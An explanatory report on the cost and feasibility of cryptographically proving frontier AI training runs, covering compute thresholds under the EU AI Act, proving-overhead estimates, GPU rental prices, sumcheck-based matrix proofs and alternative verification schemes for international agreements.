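# When a frontier-scale AI training run could be cryptographically proved

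## What proving a training run means and what it would cost today

A cryptographic proof of training is a piece of data that lets an AI developer show an outsider that a particular training procedure produced a model, without the outsider repeating the training or seeing the model or the training data. Cryptographers have built such proofs for small models. The obstacle for the largest models is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof, which estimates usually put at a thousand to a million times the amount used in training. Whether such proofs ever become feasible for these models depends on a few quantities related by fairly simple arithmetic.

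### Counting the compute of a run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Training sets these numbers. The developer usually starts with random weights and repeats a training step up to millions of times. In each step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text (the forward pass), the software works out how each weight should change to improve the predictions (the backward pass), and an optimiser makes the changes. Nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that chips use for fractions.

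The usual rule for the total is simple. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so 4 more. With P parameters and D training tokens, the compute C of the run is

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. For about 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. A calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06×10^25, about 6% more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, P is the number of active parameters.

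A developer can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The Commission's AI Office (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines for providers, if the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

Both methods work for measuring a run, but the 6PD rule ignores operations such as normalisation and element-wise addition because they add almost nothing to the total computation on a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training). A proof has to cover them too, and some operations that take a GPU almost no time are awkward to express in the algebra of a proof system.

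### Why 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP matter

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Compute was a pragmatic yardstick because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it correlates with capability and with money spent, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company could check it without access to the model. The Act's recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the figure as an "initial threshold" and mentions future adjustments. The figure was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text dated 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

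In the United States, President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set a similar threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang). Order 14148 revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), but the number is still used as a marker for the largest runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) reported estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26, and forecast between 103 and 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A run of 10^25 FLOP is therefore no longer exceptional, and 10^27 is a reasonable upper end for a calculation about the coming years.

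The law counts more than the computation in the training steps. The AI Office includes the forward passes that generated any non-public synthetic data, even for discarded samples. If a developer generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, all 100 count. The AI Office excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the recomputation of intermediate values to save memory. A developer who wanted to prove that a model stayed under the threshold would therefore also have to prove facts about how the data was made.

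Regulators currently rely on what developers report. The AI Office has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but it can check a declared figure only indirectly. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware count with the parameter count, but concede that the two can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, and that a consistent set of false records would pass. An auditor could instead retrain the model. Garg, Goel and colleagues consider this option in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* and judge it inadequate, because it costs as much as the original run and the auditor has to see everything. A proof of training would remove both objections, but only for runs that the developer declares.

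### What the proof establishes

The prover is the developer, who holds the model and the data and produces the proof. The verifier, perhaps a regulator, checks the proof using far less computation than it took to produce.

The developer must first fix what the proof is about by publishing commitments. A commitment is a short value that ties the developer to a file without revealing the file. A common way to make one is to combine the file with a secret random number and apply a hash function, which turns input of any length into a short string and makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same string. Once the string is published, the developer can no longer swap the file for another. For a large dataset, the developer can hash every item, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. The developer can then show that a batch belongs to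 the dataset using only the hashes along one branch, and the length of a branch grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, defines a proof of training using commitments, and most later work follows this definition. The prover claims to hold a model M that matches a commitment c_M and a dataset D that matches a commitment c_D, and that running training algorithm L on D produced M. The verifier receives the two commitments, the proof, and a specification of L (the architecture, number of steps, batch size and learning rate). The same commitments can be used in further proofs, for example that D contains certain examples or that an answer a user received came from M. Without such proofs, the verifier knows only that *some* committed dataset led to the model.

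The proof is worth having because it is sound and zero-knowledge. Soundness means that a prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept a false claim. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the model or the data except that the claim is true.

Checking a computation can take less work than doing it, as a classical example due to the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows. A prover claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. Multiplying them again takes about n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. The verifier can instead draw a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If the matrix entries are whole numbers modulo a large prime p, and the verifier draws the entries of r from the same range, a wrong C passes the test with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems for machine learning extend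 this idea to whole computations and add commitments so that the verifier never sees the matrices. They also work with whole numbers modulo a prime, which is one reason they are poorly suited to floating-point training.

Only the verifier saves work. The prover has to run the training and also do extra work, such as committing to intermediate values and showing that each follows from the ones before. The overhead factor is the time needed to prove a computation divided by the time needed to run it normally on comparable hardware, so it depends on what counts as running it normally. Garg and colleagues built a proof of training for logistic regression, a very simple model, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Their prover needed 518 seconds for the part that depends on the model and 3,690 seconds for checks on the data, not counting a preparatory phase that they did not time. The training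 alone took about 1 second in ordinary floating point and 11.5 seconds in the proof system's arithmetic. The overhead is therefore about 4,200 relative to floating point and about 370 relative to the proof system's arithmetic. The larger figure is the relevant one for developers, because it compares proving with ordinary training.

Some proof designs reduce the prover's overhead but produce a longer proof. Garg and colleagues contrast two families. Succinct proofs, known as zk-SNARKs, are very short, but the prover's overhead is a factor of a thousand or more. "MPC-in-the-head" techniques, in which the prover simulates a computation shared among several parties and opens some of their records, add much less work, but the proof grows as large as the computation. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that would mean sending and checking something like 10^25 elements. Only designs with short proofs, or hybrids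 of the two, are practical at this scale, and they have the high overhead.

Proofs differ in how much of the run they cover. A full proof covers every operation of every training step. In a sampled proof, the developer commits to the whole run as it proceeds, and the auditor then picks some steps at random and asks for proofs of only those. If a fraction f of the steps is false and the auditor samples n of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A sample of 300 steps gives a 95% chance if 1% of the steps are false, but only 0.03% if one step in a million is false. An outcome proof establishes a property of the finished model, such as its loss (its average prediction error) on data the verifier chose, without covering how the model was trained. Sampled and outcome proofs avoid most of the cost of a full proof, but they support weaker claims. The calculations below are for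 full proofs.

### Today's bill

The calculation starts with the cost of ordinary training on Nvidia's H100, a GPU whose speed and rental price are well documented. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5×10^10 GPU-seconds, or 6.9 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $14 million.

Multiplying by the overhead factor gives the cost of proving. Three values cover the range in the literature reasonably well. The lowest, 10^3, is the minimum that Garg and colleagues give for zk-SNARKs. The highest, 5×10^5, is an estimate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote from a governance analysis by Baker and others. The third, 10^4, is a value chosen between them.

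| Training compute | Cost of training | Proving, overhead 10^3 | Proving, overhead 10^4 | Proving, overhead 5×10^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $14 billion | $140 billion | $7 trillion |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $140 billion | $1.4 trillion | $70 trillion |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | $1.4 trillion | $14 trillion | $700 trillion |

The cost of proving a training run depends only on its compute multiplied by the proving overhead, so cutting the overhead tenfold saves as much as making the run ten times smaller.

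The assumed speed of 4×10^14 FLOP per second is well supported. It is 40% of the H100's peak, which the AI Office puts at 989×10^12, and Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60%. At the same rent, that range puts the cost of 10^25 FLOP between $9 million and $28 million. Lower-precision number formats would change the estimate more. Erben and colleagues note that 8-bit formats typically double the speed of 16-bit ones, so a developer who adopts them may pay about half as much per FLOP. If the work of proving stays the same, the overhead factor then doubles because training has become cheaper.

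The hourly rent of $2 is now low. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data that put the rent for an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August.

SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* also shows a tighter market. In its monthly history, the lower band of contract prices, apparently for one-year terms, rose from $1.45–2.00 in December 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. The index value shown is $2.82.

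Two reports from October 2026 give different figures from the same data, which came from a company called Ornn Data and was published by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* has H100 rents up 35% since January, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), also on ixbt.com, has them up 54%. The larger figure may be a misreading, because the ixbt.com article lists increases from 9% to 143%, and Asianet Newsable gives the same range for the gap between current rents and a straight-line depreciation curve. A 35% rise from just under $2 per GPU-hour gives about $2.70, close to the SemiAnalysis index. Rents near $2 are still offered on long contracts. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a Chinese offer of 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, roughly $2, for a five-year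 term.

At $2.82 an hour, every dollar figure in the table rises by 41%, and training at 10^25 FLOP costs nearly $20 million. At 4×10^14 FLOP per second and $2 an hour, training Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, would have cost $53 million, whereas Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite published estimates of $60 million to $120 million. The simple calculation is thus somewhat low, perhaps by a factor of two, but this error is small compared with that in the overhead factor, which is uncertain by a factor of 500.

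Dollar cost is also a poor guide to the largest entries, since nobody could rent that many chips at the going rate. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, after a spike in demand that its *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes to Anthropic's Claude, open models and AI companies that had recently raised money. The number of H100s that would have to run nonstop for a year is a better measure of scale.

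| Training compute | Training alone | Proving, overhead 10^3 | Proving, overhead 10^4 | Proving, overhead 5×10^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 790,000 | 7.9 million | 400 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 7.9 million | 79 million | 4 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 79 million | 790 million | 40 billion |

For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and xAI's cluster in Memphis was the first to reach 100,000, in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. The most favourable proving entry in the table needs about eight 100,000-chip clusters for a year, and the entry for 10^25 FLOP at the highest overhead needs four thousand such clusters. These counts assume that the work divides well among machines, which is plausible because different machines can prove different steps at the same time once the developer has committed to the weights at every step. A year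 is a generous deadline, since large training runs usually last two to four months. If a regulator wanted the proof within three months, producing it would take four times as many chips.

### From the bill to a date

If proving becomes cheaper at a steady rate, five quantities are enough to estimate when its cost will fall within budget. Let k be today's overhead factor, and let b be the budget share, the most anyone will spend on proving as a multiple of the cost of training. Let g be the factor by which the overhead falls each year, so g = 2 means it halves. Let h be the factor by which the price of a given amount of compute falls each year, and let c be the factor by which the compute of the largest training run grows each year.

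Suppose that the developer, or the law, sets aside a fixed share of the training cost. After t years the overhead has fallen to k/g^t, and the proof becomes affordable once this reaches b. Solving for t gives

years = log(k/b) / log(g).

The wait does not depend on the price of compute or the size of the run. Cheaper chips lower the cost of both training and proving, and a larger run comes with a larger budget. If the overhead has to fall a thousandfold and halves every year, the wait is ten years whatever the size of the run. Better hardware shortens the wait only if it helps proving more than training, and that gain is counted in g.

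A fixed sum of money leads to a different result. Take a run of a given size, say 10^25 FLOP, and a sum that a government or a company is willing to pay. The bill now falls for two reasons, better proving and cheaper compute, so it shrinks by a factor of g·h each year:

years = log(bill/sum) / log(g·h).

This date comes sooner than the date for a budget share if the gap to close is the same size and compute gets cheaper. Compute won't necessarily get cheaper every year. In 2026, h was below 1 for anyone renting H100s. The formula is more useful to a regulator with a fixed threshold than to one who wants to follow the most capable models, because a run of 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the frontier each year.

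For the frontier run the growth of training compute works against the prover. The bill rises by a factor of c each year while progress divides it by g·h, and so

years = log(bill/sum) / log(g·h/c).

When g·h equals c, the bill stays constant. When g·h is smaller, the bill grows every year, and a sum that is too small today will never be enough. When g·h is slightly larger than c, the bill shrinks, but the wait depends heavily on how fast. If the bill is a thousand times the available sum, the wait is 72 years at a net improvement of 10% a year, 38 years at 20%, and ten years if the bill halves every year. Small disagreements about how fast training runs grow or cryptography improves can therefore move the date by decades.

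The formulas also show which errors in today's bill matter. If the bill halves every year, a rent of $2.82 instead of $2 delays the date for a fixed sum by six months and does not change the date for a budget share. At the same rate of progress, an overhead of 5×10^5 instead of 10^3 delays either date by nine years. All three formulas assume smooth progress, but progress may come in jumps. If the bill otherwise halved every year, a single new proof technique that cut the overhead tenfold would bring the date forward by more than three years.

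## The view that full proofs will stay out of reach

The formulas above give a useful date only if proving keeps getting more efficient. Several detailed plans for verifying compliance with rules on AI training do not assume that it will. They rely mainly on monitoring the chips, or on re-running parts of the training on machines that both sides can secure, and they either leave out cryptographic proofs or keep them as a fallback.

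### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Inference, or running a finished model, uses fixed weights, whereas each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A full proof of training therefore has to show that each step used the previous step's output. The developer must also prove that random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, followed the declared rule, because a developer who could pick them freely might steer the result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines cryptography and machine learning, calls proving training "substantially harder" than proving inference because training is long, carries state from one step to the next, often uses randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex.

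According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), even the most efficient general-purpose proof systems cannot handle a computation as large as model training without significant optimisation. Some researchers have therefore turned to easier cases. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes adapter fine-tuning as the natural starting point, because it trains only a small set of weights attached to a finished model and leaves the large base model fixed. Training a frontier model from scratch does not have this advantage, because all the weights change.

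### Estimates of the overhead

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) gave an early version of this view. He was designing a system for governments to check large training runs, in which hundreds or thousands of chips perform thousands or millions of weight updates over weeks or months. He wrote that cryptographic approaches "cannot yet be scaled to cutting-edge model training" and ruled them out for verifying rules on large runs. He was extrapolating from related techniques, since the work he cited covered secure training across several parties and proofs of inference, not proofs of training. This was reasonable because a training run contains forward passes like those of inference, along with much other computation.

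By 2025 researchers had proved training steps for small neural networks. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), proving a program takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running it, even with the best techniques. The paper cites proofs that took over a minute for one forward pass through a network of 125 million parameters and about 15 minutes for one training step. The overhead was only about 4,200 times in Garg and colleagues' much simpler case, so 10,000 is not a strict minimum.

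Arun and colleagues, whose affiliations include the company Gensyn AI, cite the cost of proofs as a reason for a competing method, refereed delegation. A client gives the same training job to at least two companies. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their saved checkpoints to find the first training step at which they diverged, then compares hashes within that step to find the first operation that differs. The referee recomputes only that operation. The method works only if honest companies get bit-for-bit identical results, so the researchers wrote software that makes different GPUs perform floating-point operations in the same order. The software added around 60% to the cost of training a Llama model with a billion parameters. With two companies, the total is about 3.2 times the cost of ordinary training.

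At the prices used earlier, that is about $45 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, compared with $140 billion for a proof with an overhead of 10^4. But with the cheaper method, both companies see the data and the weights, and they can pass off a wrong result if they collude. A frontier developer would have to hand its data and code to another company with a cluster large enough to repeat the run. The price difference explains why a client that doesn't need secrecy would not pay for a proof, but it matters less to a developer whose main concern is secrecy.

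Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give a much higher estimate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mostly by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They describe the overhead of zk-SNARKs in early 2025 as enormous, and they are the source of the 5×10^5 figure that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote for training.

The 15-minute proof shows how a number of that size can arise. If a GPU does the same training step in 1.8 milliseconds, a proof that takes 900 seconds has an overhead of 5×10^5. If the GPU needs 90 milliseconds, the overhead is 10^4. This is a reconstruction, not Baker and colleagues' own calculation, but it shows that one experiment can support either estimate, depending on the assumed speed of ordinary training. The two estimates differ by a factor of 50, which is between five and six years of progress if the overhead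 halves every year.

Applying such a ratio to a frontier run also assumes that it holds for a network thousands of times larger, where the true ratio could be higher or lower. Small networks often leave much of a GPU idle, which makes ordinary training look slow and the overhead look smaller than it would be at full efficiency. But some of the proving work grows with the number of entries in a matrix, which rises more slowly than the number of multiplications. If the prover ran on ordinary processors and the training on a GPU, part of the ratio reflects the difference in hardware and would shrink once someone wrote a GPU version of the prover. Critics of the whole approach answer that the method itself is the obstacle, since an auditor can check what a finished model achieves with an amount of computation that, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* points out, does not depend on the number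 of training steps.

### What a proof would reveal

Baker and colleagues also object that zk-SNARKs do not hide the model's architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* adds that the proof or the verification algorithm essentially encodes the training process, which is often a trade secret. Recent designs still have this problem. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how well a model scores on chosen texts, the weights stay secret but the declared architecture is a public input.

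Reducing the computation that proofs require would not remove this objection. A developer could in principle keep the training program secret and prove only that it met some public condition, but that would probably increase the computation again. How much the disclosure matters depends on who receives it. A national regulator may have a legal duty of confidentiality, whereas rival states would be showing each other designs they regard as strategic assets.

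### Plans that do without proofs

Baker and colleagues set out six ways for states to check each other's large-scale AI work, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Security features in AI chips could log what the chips did. Network taps could record the data passing between them. Power meters and other sensors could show whether the chips did more work than their owner declared. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. None of the six depends on zero-knowledge proofs. The technical ones protect secrets with small clusters that both sides guard, or with confidential computing, a hardware feature meant to run an agreed program on data without exposing the data.

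Price is only part of the reason. A verifier in their scheme has to establish that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that no large hidden clusters exist. A proof of training helps most with the first task. Even with such a proof, a state would need sensors, inspectors or informants to look for undeclared runs.

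The alternatives also have serious weaknesses. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. They put the price of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, which is close to the cost of proving one run of 10^25 FLOP at an overhead of 10^4, although the new chips could be used for many runs and each run would need its own proof. Re-running random segments of training on trusted machines would cost far less, but a developer might be able to fake the records, and Baker and colleagues consider it unclear which additional checks would rule that out.

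Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, explicitly addresses proofs. It describes a system for two rival states. Devices on a data centre's network hash the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the traffic or the means to reproduce it. Later the other state picks some of the hashes, and the operator must feed the matching records into a sealed group of computers on the same site. Each state has its own computers in that group. They re-run the work separately, and a result is released only if their results match.

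This re-execution is the "tentative plan A". Zero-knowledge proofs are the "tentative plan B", which Cankaya would adopt if the proofs mature and become the better choice. Both plans check random samples, so even plan B would not involve a full proof of a training run.

Cankaya's requirements explain the order of the plans. He wants a system that states can deploy within weeks or months, without unproven technology. He expects it to be acceptable only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the 10% limit, an overhead of 10^4 is too high by a factor of 100,000.

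Plan A is also burdensome. It needs seals, guards and duplicate machines because neither state can trust the other's chips. Cankaya notes that researchers have demonstrated sabotage during chip manufacture that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A proof would make the sealed computers unnecessary, because the verifier does not have to trust the machine that produced it. The network devices would still be needed to show that the operator had recorded everything. The draft is one author's current best idea, published to attract corrections. It shows how a specialist would plan today and does not commit the institute to a policy.

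### Too expensive now, in time, or always

The best-supported claim is that full proofs are too expensive today. Shavit made it in 2023, and Arun and colleagues and Baker and colleagues made it in 2025. Testing it takes only a measured overhead and a price for compute, and one affordable proof of a large run would refute it. The estimates differ by a factor of 50, but this hardly affects the claim about today. Even at an overhead of 10^3, a tenth of the minimum that Arun and colleagues give, proving a 10^25 FLOP run would cost $14 billion.

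A separate claim is that proofs will still be too expensive when an agreement needs them. Cankaya comes closest to this position by asking for a system that can be ready within months, and Baker and colleagues lean towards it by building six layers of verification without proofs. Supporting the claim requires a date, a budget and a rate of improvement, as well as today's overhead. Suppose that an agreement comes in five years and that proving may cost at most 10% as much as training. The overhead would then have to fall tenfold every year from 10^4, or about 22-fold every year from 5×10^5. If it only halves each year, reaching 10% would take about 17 years from the lower figure and 22 from the higher one.

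The length of that wait depends largely on the budget. Cankaya concedes that huge costs would be sensible if they prevented a catastrophe. If the overhead started at 10^4 and fell at the same rate, a government willing to spend ten times the cost of training would wait ten years. The date of an agreement is also hard to predict. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a severe threat can quickly bring about cooperation, even between rivals. A method still ten years from being affordable would be little use in the first months after such a shock.

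A proof could still be useful later. In Cankaya's design, the verifier can challenge old records for as long as the operator stores them, including with methods that did not exist when the work was done. A state that forges its records now therefore risks being exposed by a future proof. That risk may deter cheating, but a proof that arrives years late cannot stop a dangerous run.

None of these authors claims that full proofs will always be too expensive. Shavit wrote "yet", Baker and colleagues dated their assessment to early 2025, and Cankaya leaves room for using proofs if they mature. To show that proofs will always be too expensive for a developer who sets aside a share of the training budget, one would need a reason why proving must remain thousands of times more expensive than training. A decade of slow progress would not be enough. Freivalds' test is slight evidence against such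 a barrier, because its prover only has to multiply the matrices. But its verifier reads the matrices in full, and a proof that is both short and secret requires more work from the prover.

A sponsor with a fixed budget might never be able to prove each year's largest training run, even if no mathematical barrier exists, because growth in training compute can cancel the gains from better proofs and cheaper chips.

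## The view that proving costs can fall far enough

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training, and proving it can take very little computation beyond the multiplication itself. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, gave a protocol in which the prover multiplies two matrices by any method and then does a little extra work to prove the result. This extra work is a smaller share of the total when the matrices are larger. The case for practical proofs of training starts from this result and depends on how low the overhead stays in a real training run.

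### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Unlike Freivalds' test, Thaler's protocol doesn't require the verifier to read the whole product. It uses sumcheck, a method that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point. A 2 × 2 example shows all the steps.

Take a matrix X with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix Y with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Z has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. Each matrix then has a formula that gives the entry in row i and column j:

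X(i, j) = 1 + 2i + j

Y(i, j) = 5 + 2i + j

Z(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

For example, X(1, 0) = 3 is the first entry of the second row. The formulas also work for numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different matrices have formulas that disagree at almost every point, so comparing the formulas at a single random point will very probably show that the matrices differ.

1. The verifier picks a random point, say i = 3 and j = 2. The prover's claimed product gives Z(3, 2) = 121.
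2. By the rule for multiplying matrices, Z(3, 2) must equal X(3, 0)·Y(0, 2) + X(3, 1)·Y(1, 2), which is 7·7 + 8·9.
3. The prover sends the terms of that sum as one polynomial, g(k) = X(3, k)·Y(k, 2) = 49 + 21k + 2k².
4. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.
5. The verifier picks a random k, say 5, and finds g(5) = 204. It then works out X(3, 5) = 12 and Y(5, 2) = 17. Their product is also 204, so it accepts.

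Suppose the prover had changed the last entry of Z from 50 to 51. The claim in the first step would then be 127, and the prover would need a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 127. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random k almost always exposes the false one. Real proofs do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the verifier can pick k from a huge range of numbers.

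For n × n matrices, the sum has n terms. The verifier replaces the binary digits of k with random numbers one at a time, and each round halves the number of terms left. The prover's main extra work is evaluating the three formulas at the verifier's random point, which takes about n² multiplications per matrix. The rounds add only a small multiple of n multiplications. The total extra work is therefore about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the product itself, or about 0.02% at n = 16,384.

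A prover would lose this advantage if it went back to the full matrices for every term of every round, which takes about n³ operations again. Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* explains that each matrix entry affects at most three of the values the prover needs in a round, so the prover can avoid most of this work. In the lecture's timings, multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices by the simple method took 18.23 seconds, and proving the result took another 0.13 seconds, or 0.7%. At half that width, proving added 1.4%. The prover and verifier exchanged fewer than 300 bytes.

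Those percentages don't carry over directly to a GPU. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 would multiply the larger matrices in about 43 microseconds, and 0.13 seconds is 3,000 times as long. A prover written for GPUs would close part of that gap, but the H100 gets its speed from hardware designed to multiply matrices of short numbers, not to do arithmetic modulo a large prime.

### What the prover must commit to during training

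In the example, the verifier computed X(3, 5) and Y(5, 2) itself, so it had to know both matrices. When the matrices are secret, the prover commits to them in advance and later proves each formula's value at the chosen point. The work of committing is proportional to the number of entries. To check a finished model, *zkLLMPoT* commits to the weights once and reuses that commitment in every audit, but a proof of training needs new commitments at every step.

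If a network consisted only of matrix products, the prover could turn a claim about one layer's output into a claim about its input, and so on down to the first layer, without committing to anything in between. Activation functions prevent this. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, and no short formula of additions and multiplications does the same. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) handles ReLU exactly by having the prover supply the sign and absolute value of each input. This requires the prover to commit to the numbers entering and leaving the activation function, and to the corresponding gradients, at every layer and every training step.

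Because each layer's inputs and outputs now have their own commitments, Sun and colleagues' prover can stack matching operations from different layers and steps and prove them together, in any order. This makes the proof shorter and the work easier to run in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the number of values the prover has to commit to, which largely determines the proving cost.

### Why the overhead falls with scale

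The following estimate is a rough count of committed values. It is new to this report and does not appear in any of the papers discussed here, and most of its inputs are assumptions.

Let N be the number of parameters and B the number of tokens in one training step. By the usual rule, the step takes 6NB FLOP. Suppose the prover commits to s values for each parameter, such as the updated weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages, and to a values for each token, mainly activations and their gradients. That makes sN + aB values in total. Let q be the number of FLOP a GPU could have done in the time it takes to prove one committed value. The overhead factor is then

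q(sN + aB) / 6NB = q(s/6B + a/6N).

The first term shrinks as the batch grows, because the prover commits to each weight once per step no matter how many tokens use it. The second term shrinks if parameters grow faster than the number of activations per token.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384, so each layer passes on 16,384 numbers per token. If each layer needs 30 committed values per unit of width, about 15 each for the forward and backward passes, then a is 30 × 126 × 16,384, or about 6×10^7. If one GPU proves 10^7 values per second and could otherwise do 4×10^14 FLOP per second, q is 4×10^7. The activations then add about 1,000 to the overhead. With ten values per parameter and 10 million tokens per step, the parameters add only about 7.

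| Values proved per second per GPU | Overhead factor | Cost of proving 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10,000 | $140 billion |
| 10^7 | 1,000 | $14 billion |
| 10^8 | 100 | $1.4 billion |

An experiment by Sun and colleagues gives the middle row some support. Their GPU software proved a training step in under a second for a network with just over 10 million parameters. If the prover committed to each weight at least once, it handled at least about 10 million values per second. But the network was tiny by frontier standards, and each step used only 64 images.

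Small batches also give such experiments a higher overhead than a frontier run would have. With one committed value per parameter and 64 examples per step, the parameter term alone is about 100,000 at the same proving speed. With 10 million tokens per step, it is below 1. Multiplying a small experiment's overhead by the compute of a frontier run could therefore greatly overstate the compute needed to prove that run, even if the prover never gets faster.

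The saving from larger models is much smaller. A model of this type has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, while its activations per token grow with layers × width. Adding layers increases both in the same proportion, so the activation term changes only with width and is roughly 0.42q divided by the width.

A developer with 100 times more compute might train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data. The model's width would grow about 2.2-fold if its depth grew in proportion, or 3.2-fold if its depth stayed the same, and the proving overhead would fall by the same factor. If better software also halves the overhead every year, the extra scale makes a proof affordable one to two years sooner for a sponsor whose budget is a fixed share of the training cost. But the total proving bill still rises 32- to 46-fold, so the extra scale doesn't help a sponsor with a fixed sum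 who wants to prove the largest run.

Proving takes more compute relative to training for models that use only some of their weights on each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters but uses roughly 32 billion on any token. The prover would have to account for nearly all the weights at each step, while the training compute depends on the active ones. With the same batch and proving speed, the parameter term rises from 7 to about 210.

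### What the simple estimate leaves out

The largest omission is attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. Llama 3.1 405B makes these comparisons in 128 heads per layer. In a text of 8,192 tokens, a token follows about 4,096 others on average, so the model computes about 66 million attention scores per token across all its layers. Committing to one value per score would double the overhead to about 2,100. Committing to four, to cover the later calculations and the backward pass, would raise it to about 5,400. Longer texts would raise it further, unless a new method avoids committing to the scores.

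Non-linear functions such as exponentials need lookups, in which the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. *zkLLMPoT* uses lookups for activation functions, normalisation and attention. Rounding after each multiplication needs similar checks. A lookup typically adds further values, and if these triple the work per committed value, the overhead reaches about 16,000.

That brings the estimate back to around 10^4, in line with many current estimates. The argument from scale therefore shows only that the proving overhead need not be far higher for frontier models than for small ones, not that it is low now.

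Memory is a practical difficulty more than a source of extra computation. Even without the attention scores, a step of 10 million tokens produces 6×10^14 committed values. At four bytes each, they fill 2.5 petabytes, or the memory of 31,000 H100s. The prover would have to split the step into pieces and regenerate the values for each piece by repeating that part of the training. Repeating the whole run once adds only one training run's worth of computation to an overhead of thousands.

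The prover must then join the pieces, and the steps, into a single proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 15-minute proof of a training step, does this recursively, so each new proof also establishes that the earlier ones are valid. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps it covers. The paper uses a specialised method of joining proofs, and its full system runs 24 times faster than one built on general-purpose recursive proofs.

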